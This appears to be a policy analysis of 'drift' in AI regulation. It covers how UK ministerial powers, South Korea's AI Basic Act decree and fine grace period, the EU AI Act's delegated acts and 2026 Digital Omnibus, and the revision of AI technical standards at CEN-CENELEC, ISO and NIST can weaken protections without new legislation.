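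Critics objected to how much ministers would be left to decide. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University and legal adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, as saying the power was "basically" introducing a third of the Online Safety Act. Parliament could only vote yes or no on the resulting rules. In the Lords debate of 18 March, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker complained that standard procedures "will not give this House the scrutiny needed".

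The first regulations would probably add protection, since the Act currently imposes no such duties for the chatbots they target. Later regulations are a greater concern because they could exempt a type of chatbot or raise a threshold. If a change plainly increased the risk to users, a court could find that it fell outside the permitted purpose, but a modest exemption would be harder to challenge. The government has already said that exemptions and thresholds will keep the rules "targeted and proportionate", and a minister could defend each new one in the same terms.

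Elsewhere in the same package, ministers accepted a firmer limit on their power over the list of child cruelty offences that require an offender to notify the police. They can add offences but cannot remove any that the Act lists. The memorandum describes no such limit on the AI power. Another change loosens control by letting regulations about preserving a dead child's social media data refer to an outside document as amended from time to time. A research organisation could then alter the rule by publishing a new list of popular services, without a new instrument. The government justified this by saying that children change services too quickly for regulations to keep up.

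### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after the ruling and opposition parties reached an agreement, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the Act applies to three areas. Officials described its safety duties for the most powerful systems as the first of their kind in any country's law. The Act contains these duties, but a presidential decree settles much of what they mean in practice.

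| Type of system | Duties in the Act | Details in the decree |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance AI | Manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life | The amount of training compute at which the duties begin |
| High-impact AI, used where it could seriously affect people | Adopt a user protection plan, provide human oversight and keep records of safety measures | Criteria for deciding which systems qualify |
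| Generative AI | Tell users that AI produced the output | How to inform users, including when output is hard to tell from reality |

The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the decree and publishes it for comment, and the President signs the final version. The Assembly does not vote on it. The President signed this decree, number 36053, on 21 January 2026, the day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

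The threshold barely changed during drafting. The September 2025 draft set it at a total of 10^26 operations over the whole of training, a figure also used in American rules. Some English summaries mistakenly give it as operations per second. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticised the draft for adding a "high-performance" category to a law that already had a "high-impact" one, because one product could fall under both and have two sets of duties. Comments during the public notice period dealt with definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact systems. On 24 December the ministry said it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^26 in late January.

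Businesses had input into this process. The law firm Shin & Kim, which helps companies comply with the Act, writes that it took part in "numerous discussions and deliberations" from enactment to enforcement. This shows that the firm had access, but not what it asked for or whether it got it.

The ministry conceded more on fines. It refused requests to suspend the duties themselves but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* gives the maximum fine as 30 million won per violation, roughly $20,000, and the end of the grace period as 22 January 2027. Until then the ministry can still inspect companies, order them to correct violations and suspend services it considers a safety threat. However, fines are also on hold for refusing an inspection or ignoring a corrective order, so some of those powers are harder to enforce than usual.

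This was a loosening, but the ministry announced it before the law took effect, and it has an end date. It would begin to look like drift if the ministry kept extending the period for years, a few months at a time and with a new reason each time. Companies may well ask for such extensions. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported in October that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had presented Korea's first year, with its emphasis on guidance over penalties, as an example for other countries. AWS sells AI services, so it has an obvious interest in that approach.

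The threshold could also become less effective without any amendment. If developers can train very capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations, compute alone would not bring those models under Korea's high-performance duties. Setting the threshold by decree helps against this kind of policy drift because the government can lower the number without a new Act, but it could also raise the number just as easily.

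### Amendments since January 2026

The Assembly has also amended the Act, with effect from 21 July 2026, to require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy and to provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Neither measure concerns the compute threshold or the fines.

Members also introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August. 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes eight. Five would add protection; for example, one would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety, and another would treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Two would ease the rules, by confirming that developers may train on non-personal data and by dropping the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction.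 The eighth would divide the labelling duty between developers and the companies that use their models. None of the nine had passed by early August, so they are evidence only of what members wanted.

More amendments are likely. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that in November South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to revise the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Ten days later, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Act for leaving it unclear who owes which duties, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Until that is settled, the strength of the high-impact rules will depend a good deal on how officials interpret them, and that interpretation can change without an amendment.

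### Changing a settled rule and filling in a new one

When British ministers amend an Act by regulation, anyone can compare the new text with what Parliament first agreed. Korea's 10^26 threshold appears in a decree rather than in the Act, so a later decree could weaken it without contradicting anything the Assembly had approved. The first decree, from January 2026, has to serve as the baseline.

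The two countries are closer on chatbots. The British regulations will fill a gap in the Online Safety Act, and ministers will set the detailed duties from the start, as they largely did in Korea. The main difference is that both Houses of Parliament must approve the British regulations, whereas the Korean decree needed a public notice period and the President's signature. The EU's delegated acts take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, which is closer to Britain's negative procedure.

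A vote on each instrument would still not show the combined effect of several instruments. Some British regulations must be reviewed periodically, but neither country's ordinary approval procedure requires anyone to compare the latest version with the first.

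## The EU AI Act: what the Commission can change, and the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring that comparison. It allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend parts of the law by delegated act, but several provisions allow this only if the overall level of protection does not fall. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the Act themselves. They postponed the Act's main duties and gave the Commission new powers to make changes later.

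Apart from its bans, the Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and monitoring students during exams. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under a law listed in Annex I. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

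### Delegated acts under Articles 6, 7 and 51

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of the Act, including the Commission's main powers:

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Test it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Add, modify or delete the conditions that exempt a listed use from high-risk status | The change must not lower the overall protection that the Act provides |
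| Article 7, additions | Add a use to Annex III, or modify one | The use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed |
| Article 7, removals | Remove a use from Annex III | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and overall protection under EU law does not fall |
| Article 51 | Change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk | The threshold must reflect the state of the art |

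Article 6 exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems meet a condition, but they must document their reasoning and register the system. Loosening a condition could therefore exempt many systems at once, without an official approving each one.

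On paper, the Commission may loosen the rules by adding or modifying a condition if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must tighten them by deleting a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection.

Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III only in areas the annex already covers, such as education or employment. Adding a new area requires legislation, as does any change to the list of banned practices. The Commission can also modify a listed use, and the Act sets no explicit test for modifications that narrow one. Opponents of such a change could argue that narrowing is a partial removal and must meet the stricter test for removals, but the wording is unclear on this.

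Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which are both reasons to lower it. But if "the state of the art" means the few leading models, the Commission could raise the threshold as those models grow, and Article 51 has no non-regression wording to prevent this.

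If the Commission raised the threshold, it could still designate individual models below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But models below the threshold would face the extra duties only if officials chose to act. Providers can check for themselves whether a model meets a numerical threshold, and outsiders can often estimate this, but both have to wait for officials to designate a model.

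### Implementing acts and guidelines

The Act uses implementing acts mostly for procedure, such as how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and how national authorities run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision. Committees of member states' representatives, chaired by the Commission, give opinions on the drafts (European Commission, 2024). Parliament and the Council can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers but cannot veto it. Some implementing acts could affect substance. For example, the Commission may set common rules for general-purpose models if it finds the industry's code of practice inadequate.

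Guidelines are even easier to change. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act, and those on Article 6 must include examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission must involve the AI Board, a body of national representatives, but neither Parliament nor the Council has a right to object. The Commission can update the guidelines whenever it thinks this is necessary. Guidelines do not bind courts, but many companies will probably follow the examples, so moving an example from the high-risk list to the other list could change how companies behave without any amendment to the law.

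### How Parliament and the Council can object

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from every member state before adopting a delegated act. After adopting it, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months.

Blocking an act takes a qualified majority in the Council or an absolute majority in Parliament (Kaeding and Stack, 2016, *A dearth of legislative vetoes*). An absolute majority is more than half of all members, including those who are absent. Parliament has 720 seats, so it needs 361 votes, and a vote of 340 to 200 in favour of blocking the act would not be enough. The legislators can reject the text but not rewrite it, as with most British statutory instruments.

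The 2026 amendment gave the Commission the power to change the technical codes that describe which AI systems an assessment body may check. Article 97 lets Parliament or the Council revoke this power but, in what looks like a drafting slip, omits it from the paragraph on objecting to individual acts.

The Commission received its original powers for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on them at least nine months before that period ends. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. For the current period, that deadline falls around the start of May 2029, a few weeks before the next European elections are due. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time. This can prevent further weakening but does not reverse earlier weakening, because delegated acts already in force stay in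 force.

### How often they block delegated acts

Parliament and the Council rarely block Commission measures. Kaeding and Stack found that Parliament vetoed 13 between 2006 and 2016, five of them delegated acts and eight under an older procedure. The Council vetoed 14, including two delegated acts. They put these vetoes at less than 0.8% of Parliament's files and 0.2% of the Council's. The percentages seem to use different totals, so the counts are probably the safer figures.

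As in Britain, the European Parliament may have more influence than its few rejections suggest. Kaeding and Stack argue that the Commission dislikes open conflict with Parliament and will often make concessions before a vote. These negotiations mostly happen in private, which makes the theory hard to test. They may also let lobbyists win concessions through individual legislators, and those concessions might not favour safety.

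In April 2024 Parliament vetoed a delegated act defining engineered nanomaterials in food, because members wanted a lower, stricter threshold. Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’* (2024) gives the result as 388 to 188, with 47 abstentions. That was 35 votes more than the required majority of Parliament's 705 seats at the time. A proposal to raise the 10^25 threshold could lead to a similar dispute, since it would also concern a number in a technical definition.

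### What the non-regression wording requires

Articles 6 and 7 use different baselines for protection. Changing the Article 6 conditions must not decrease the overall level of protection "provided for by this Regulation". Removing a system from Annex III must not decrease protection "under Union law", which lets the Commission count safeguards in other laws, such as data protection law. The word "overall" also leaves room for trade-offs, because the Commission could loosen one condition, tighten another and argue that the overall level of protection had not changed.

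The hardest question about drift is what "this Regulation" means after several amendments, which the text leaves unclear. If it means the Act as the legislators wrote it, the Commission must consider the combined effect of all its changes. If it means the Act as amended by earlier delegated acts, each change needs only to be consistent with the previous version, and drift remains possible.

To remove software that detects cheating in exams from Annex III, for example, the Commission would have to show that the software no longer posed any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 7 lists eleven criteria for this assessment. Several would count against removal, since students depend on the outcome, have less power than their school and may struggle to reverse a finding that they cheated. A lack of documented harm would count in favour, as would effective redress under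 other EU laws.

The Commission would also have to show that removal did not decrease overall protection. It might point out that data protection law already lets people contest some automated decisions. Opponents could reply that data protection law does not make a provider test the software's accuracy before selling it, so removal would leave students less protected. Article 7 does not repeat Article 6's requirement for "concrete and reliable evidence", which may make a removal based on weak evidence easier to defend.

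Parliament and the Council could block the removal for any reason. If they let it pass, anyone who challenged it in court would bear the burden of proof. EU judges usually give the Commission wide discretion over complex technical assessments and look for manifest errors.

Under the EU treaties, any member state, the Parliament or the Council has two months after a delegated act is published to ask the EU courts to annul it, and does not have to show that the act affects it. A single government that lost the argument in the Council could therefore still sue, and the non-regression wording would give it a legal ground. It would have less to rely on if the Commission raised the threshold in Article 51.

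Students and campaign groups would find it much harder to challenge the removal of a duty directly. Private parties must normally show that an act concerns them directly, a test that the EU courts apply strictly. They could challenge the removal indirectly through a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. But they would first need a dispute to bring, which would be difficult because nobody can breach a duty that no longer exists.

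### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 as part of a plan to simplify EU digital law. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that the amendment would give companies more time to adapt, and that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier.

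Parliament adopted its amendments to the proposal on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April, but a dispute over the products in Annex I delayed it. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they were under pressure to finish before the high-risk duties began in August. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates Parliament's final vote to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties had been due to begin.

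*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reasons the legislators gave were late harmonised standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which they said had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also said their changes would not reduce the level of protection.

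That is hard to reconcile with a 16-month delay in the Annex III duties. The legislators could fairly reply that the duties would have protected people less than the text suggested, because neither companies nor regulators were ready for them. But some of the loss will outlast the delay, because most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Postponing the duties also moved this cut-off. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in early 2027 can now remain exempt unless it significantly changes the tool's design. It can also sell further copies after the cut-off, because one earlier sale of the same model is enough to exempt them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

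The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act. But the Commission will add them as health and safety requirements, so it is less clear how they will cover fundamental rights, which the AI Act also protects. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object to these delegated acts, extendable by two, whereas the AI Act allows three months, extendable by three.

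### What the legislators restored and added

Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's cuts. The proposal would have ended companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, as WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* reported. Parliament opposed this, according to Mondaq, and the final text weakens the duty instead. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they exempt under Article 6. The legislators kept this requirement but shortened the form.

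The legislators' change to the timetable matters more for drift. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun some months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The legislators instead fixed the dates in the Act, so another postponement would require another law.

Some parts of the omnibus made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators also shortened the proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content, which now ends on 2 December 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote. The AI Office, the part of the Commission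 that supervises general-purpose models, gained powers to inspect premises and to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

### The case against the amendment

The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It published a staff working document with the proposal and relied on several consultations. According to the Council of the European Union's copy of the proposal, these included a public consultation, a call for evidence, a panel of smaller firms and a "reality check" in which stakeholders described their experience of the rules. Such methods are good at finding out what compliance costs companies, but less good at showing what people who never deal with the Act directly would lose.

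Some critics accepted simplification within limits. *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, supported making the rules clearer and more coherent as long as this did not lower the existing standard. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for a European Parliament committee, distinguished administrative simplification from more substantive changes in the proposals. The omnibus contains both. It reduces paperwork by allowing a single application from bodies that assess several types of product, but it also removes some duties for a time by delaying their start dates.

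More changes may follow. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the omnibus package as a first step, to be followed by a wider "fitness check" of EU digital rules that will focus on their cumulative impact. The Commission could also measure how much protection successive amendments have removed, but that is a separate exercise.

### The power to limit overlapping duties

Parliament and the Council legislated the postponement openly. They voted on published dates after months of argument, and their members knew that the duties would start later, so the postponement was not drift, even if it reduced protection. But the same votes also gave the Commission a power it can use later through a lighter procedure.

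Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit duties on high-risk AI in Annex I products where the relevant product law offers equivalent or higher protection. A medical device maker, for example, may already have to manage many of the same risks under medical device law, and repeating the work would not make anyone safer. The limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the Commission will use implementing acts, but the official text specifies delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can block.

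This broad power covers 16 articles of the AI Act, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, and 11 product laws remain in the relevant part of Annex I. The Commission could limit many requirements separately, each for one type of product, and defend each limitation as removing a duplicate. Some of these limitations would probably be justified. But the product law only has to match the Act on "health, safety or fundamental rights", so a law that was strong on safety and weak on discrimination might pass this part of the test. Protection against discrimination would then depend on the requirement to preserve overall protection.

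Timing makes equivalence harder to judge. The Commission must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties on these products begin, so it must decide which duties are redundant before companies have had to comply with them and without evidence of how well they work. The power lasts for five years from 27 July 2026 and then renews as the older powers do, so the Commission could return to the subject after the duties have started.

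The omnibus also moved some decisions to lighter procedures. Previously the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act, after a committee of member states had considered it. Now it publishes its own assessment of whether the code is adequate, taking account of the AI Board's opinion. The legislators reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect. The Commission will also issue guidance with a voluntary template for plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale, instead of a binding template.

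### Draft acts and deadlines

The Commission had made little use of its older powers by the time the omnibus took effect. In Osborne Clarke's text of 30 July 2026, the computing threshold is still 10^25 and Article 6 still has its original four conditions.

The Commission has been more active on procedure. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists rules for general-purpose models and regulatory sandboxes among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The Commission has also consulted on a draft implementing regulation on how it would evaluate general-purpose models and conduct enforcement proceedings. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, the draft requires providers to give timely access to source code, model weights and infrastructure, and sets criteria for the independence of outside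 experts. These rules would make existing duties easier to enforce, so a lighter procedure would probably strengthen protection here.

The machinery requirements will be a harder test because the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to machinery even if the Commission misses the August 2028 deadline. A late delegated act would therefore leave AI in machinery without the equivalent protection that legislators promised.

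## Technical standards for AI: revision in Europe, at ISO and at NIST

One of the main reasons EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties was that the technical standards were late. The Act depends on standards because its wording is general. For instance, it requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how a provider should measure accuracy or what score is enough.

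Harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested, supply this detail. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is adequate. Most will probably follow the standard, so a revision can change how companies test their systems while the Act stays the same.

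### How JTC 21 makes a standard

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations in Brussels, develop most European standards. Their members are national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts write drafts in working groups. A later change to a standard can avoid some of the stages that the first edition normally goes through:

| Stage | First edition | Later change |
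|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for a standard, after member states' representatives vote on the request | Can rely on the original request while it remains in force |
| Drafting | A working group looks for a text that its experts can accept | An amendment opens only the clauses it changes |
| Public enquiry | National bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote, usually over 12 weeks | A corrigendum, which corrects errors, skips this stage |
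| Formal vote | National bodies vote on the final text | The committee can skip this after a positive enquiry if the text needs no technical changes |
| Assessment | The Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act | Still necessary for legal effect |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal | Still necessary for legal effect |

The last two stages are the firmest check. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and publishes the reference only if the assessment is positive. The earlier stages determine how many other people read the new text and how much of it they read. In an enquiry on an amendment, national bodies and the public mainly see the altered clauses.

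### The October 2025 decision

By 2025 JTC 21 was badly behind schedule. According to a presentation in the files of the Council of the European Union, the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, although the high-risk duties were then due to begin in August that year. The presentation attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the work and the time it took to reach consensus. Many of the experts had also never drafted a standard.

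On 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary package, intended to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, it could go to publication without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

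MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that some of the committee's own experts, who led several AI standards projects, wrote to CEN and CENELEC to argue that handing drafts to a handpicked group broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) notes that CEN and CENELEC relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure, and that supporters saw the open enquiry as a sufficient safeguard. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

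Postponing the comments matters more for later revisions than who writes the drafts, which the objectors concentrated on. Normally, if someone points out a gap during the enquiry, the working group must respond before publication. Under the exceptional procedure, the gap could go into the published standard, and the person who found it would have to wait for a second edition. That edition might well be stronger as a result, but by then companies would have built their systems around the first one and would have a reason to resist expensive changes.

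CEN and CENELEC have used the shortcut less than its critics feared, at least for the standards furthest along. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to be finished. The working group agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. National bodies then approved the standard in a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. Danish Standards reported in July that the committee was working through comments on the computer vision draft before a new vote.

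Enquiries on four other drafts, covering taxonomy, cybersecurity, risk management and logging, were due to close in July and August 2026. Enquiries on the bias and data quality drafts were not due to open until September. If they ran for the usual length, they would end in about December, so the two drafts could meet the original target only by going almost straight from enquiry to publication. There is less reason to do so now that the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

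### Dated and undated references

When a law cites a standard with its year of publication (a dated reference), it means that edition only. An undated reference means whichever edition is current, including any amendments.

Suppose the 2026 edition of a standard required providers to recheck a hiring tool for bias every year, and a 2030 edition allowed three years between checks. Under a law that cited the 2026 edition, the annual interval would still apply. If the law gave no year, the longer interval would apply as soon as the standards body published the new edition, without any legislator or official having decided to accept it.

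The EU cites standards by dated edition, as in "EN 18286:2026". A new edition therefore gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission has assessed and cited it. When the Commission cites a new edition, it usually sets a date for withdrawing the old reference, to give companies time to adapt.

Dated references allow a form of policy drift. If researchers find a serious flaw in a cited test method, companies can keep using the method, and keep the presumption of conformity, until the Commission withdraws or restricts the reference. They can do so even if the experts have fixed the flaw in a new edition that the Commission has not yet cited.

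Undated references can also come in indirectly, because standards often take definitions or test methods from other standards. If a cited standard does this without giving a year, later changes to the other document apply to it too. The international committee on AI plans to amend ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, to cover AI agents. A standard with an undated reference to those definitions could then cover more or fewer systems, even though its own text and its citation in the Official Journal had not changed.

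### Objections and court rulings

Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, before or after citation, if they think it does not fully meet the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives and then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference. It announces these decisions on its public web page, *Notification system*. Companies, unions and campaign groups cannot formally object themselves, so they have to persuade a government or Parliament to do it.

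A revised standard is judged by whether it satisfies the Act, whatever the previous edition required. One advantage of this baseline is that it stays fixed when the committee revises the text. But the Act's wording is so general that a standard could become much weaker and still pass. If one edition required accuracy tests on ten groups of people and the next required five, an objector would have to show that five was too few under the Act, not just that the number had halved.

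The EU's Court of Justice has given people outside the standards bodies some further means of checking a revision. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier of crushed stone, blaming pyrite in the stone for cracks in the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could answer, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, from the initial request to publication.

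National courts can therefore ask the Court of Justice what a cited AI standard means, which limits how far companies and auditors can reinterpret it. The case did not settle whether the Court could strike down a standard for being too weak. It gave the Commission a reason to assess standards more carefully, and industry groups have since complained that the Commission's checks delay citations.

*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024) concerned public access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies usually sell. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for free copies of four such standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright. The Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law that applies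 to them. Anyone can now ask the Commission for two successive editions of a harmonised standard and compare them.

The ruling did not open up the discussions that lead to a revision. A complaint to the European Ombudsman pointed out that the minutes and other documents of JTC 21 are not public, and that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who the committee's members are or which interests they represent. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in the summer of 2025. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A reader who finds that a requirement has been deleted may still have no way of learning who proposed the deletion or why.

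### Who can follow every revision

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, 55% in total (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies.

National standards bodies cast the votes, so a majority of the experts is not a majority of the votes. The European Commission (2025) told the group that many more organisations and experts concerned with fundamental rights were taking part than for other product safety laws. Both statements can be true, since product safety committees have traditionally had few such members. Outsiders cannot easily check the balance today, because the Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no documents on the experts' affiliations.

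Taking part is expensive because experts or their employers pay for their time and travel, and some national bodies also charge a fee. The EU helps fund four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, but they have no vote on the final standard. In October 2025 the international committee on AI held its plenary meeting in Sydney, four weeks before JTC 21 met in Copenhagen. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend the Sydney meeting in person, so they relied on the meeting documents. The newsletter gives no reason, but a week in Australia is a considerable expense for a union or a charity.

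The public enquiry is much easier to join. CEN (2025) reports that 31 of its national members, or 91%, have online platforms for comments, and all of them make drafts available on request. But enquiries can overlap, as in early July 2026, when four AI drafts were open at once. A small organisation would probably have to choose among them, while a large provider could assign a specialist to each.

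Revisions make this imbalance worse. A company whose product depends on a standard has a reason to send someone every time the committee reopens it. A charity may find the money to help draft the first edition, while the subject is in the news, but have nobody to send for a revision five years later.

### Review and amendment at ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and audit its own work. Outside auditors can certify that it meets these requirements.

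ISO reviews every international standard at least once every five years. National members vote on whether to confirm, amend, revise or withdraw it. ISO published 42001 in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. If members confirm the standard, its text can stay the same for another five years.

At ISO, a revision replaces the whole document. It usually goes through a committee draft and then a formal draft, which needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. An amendment changes or adds particular provisions. It can enter the process at a later stage, and if its draft passes a three-month ballot and needs no technical changes, ISO can publish it without a final ballot. Members can start an amendment at any time, without waiting for the five-yearly review.

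ISO normally allows no more than two amendments to a standard before the committee must prepare a new edition. This limits how many small changes can pile up in separate documents, and it puts the whole text in front of the members again. However, they do not have to compare the new edition with the original.

Amendments often add requirements. In February 2024 ISO amended dozens of its management standards at once, including the one on information security, to require organisations to consider whether climate change is a relevant issue for them. The planned change to ISO/IEC 22989 would help bring that standard up to date on AI agents, which few people used when ISO published it in 2022.

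Parts of 42001 leave organisations enough discretion that practice can loosen without an amendment. The standard requires organisations to repeat their risk assessments at "planned intervals", so one that moved from annual assessments to one every three years could still comply if its auditor accepted the new plan. Members would not see this in a five-yearly review of the text unless they also looked at how organisations were applying it.

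### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and advises organisations on how to identify, measure and reduce the risks of AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

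The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to revise it and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan presented this as part of protecting free speech and American values in AI.

How much protection this would remove depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. In one category of the framework, NIST tells organisations to give priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. It could delete that phrase and still advise companies to have people from different disciplines look for problems. It could also keep its separate advice on harmful bias, which includes testing whether a system treats groups of people unfairly. The loss would be much larger if NIST removed that advice too. NIST also suggests measuring the environmental impact of AI, and it could keep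 that suggestion if it removed only explicit references to climate change.

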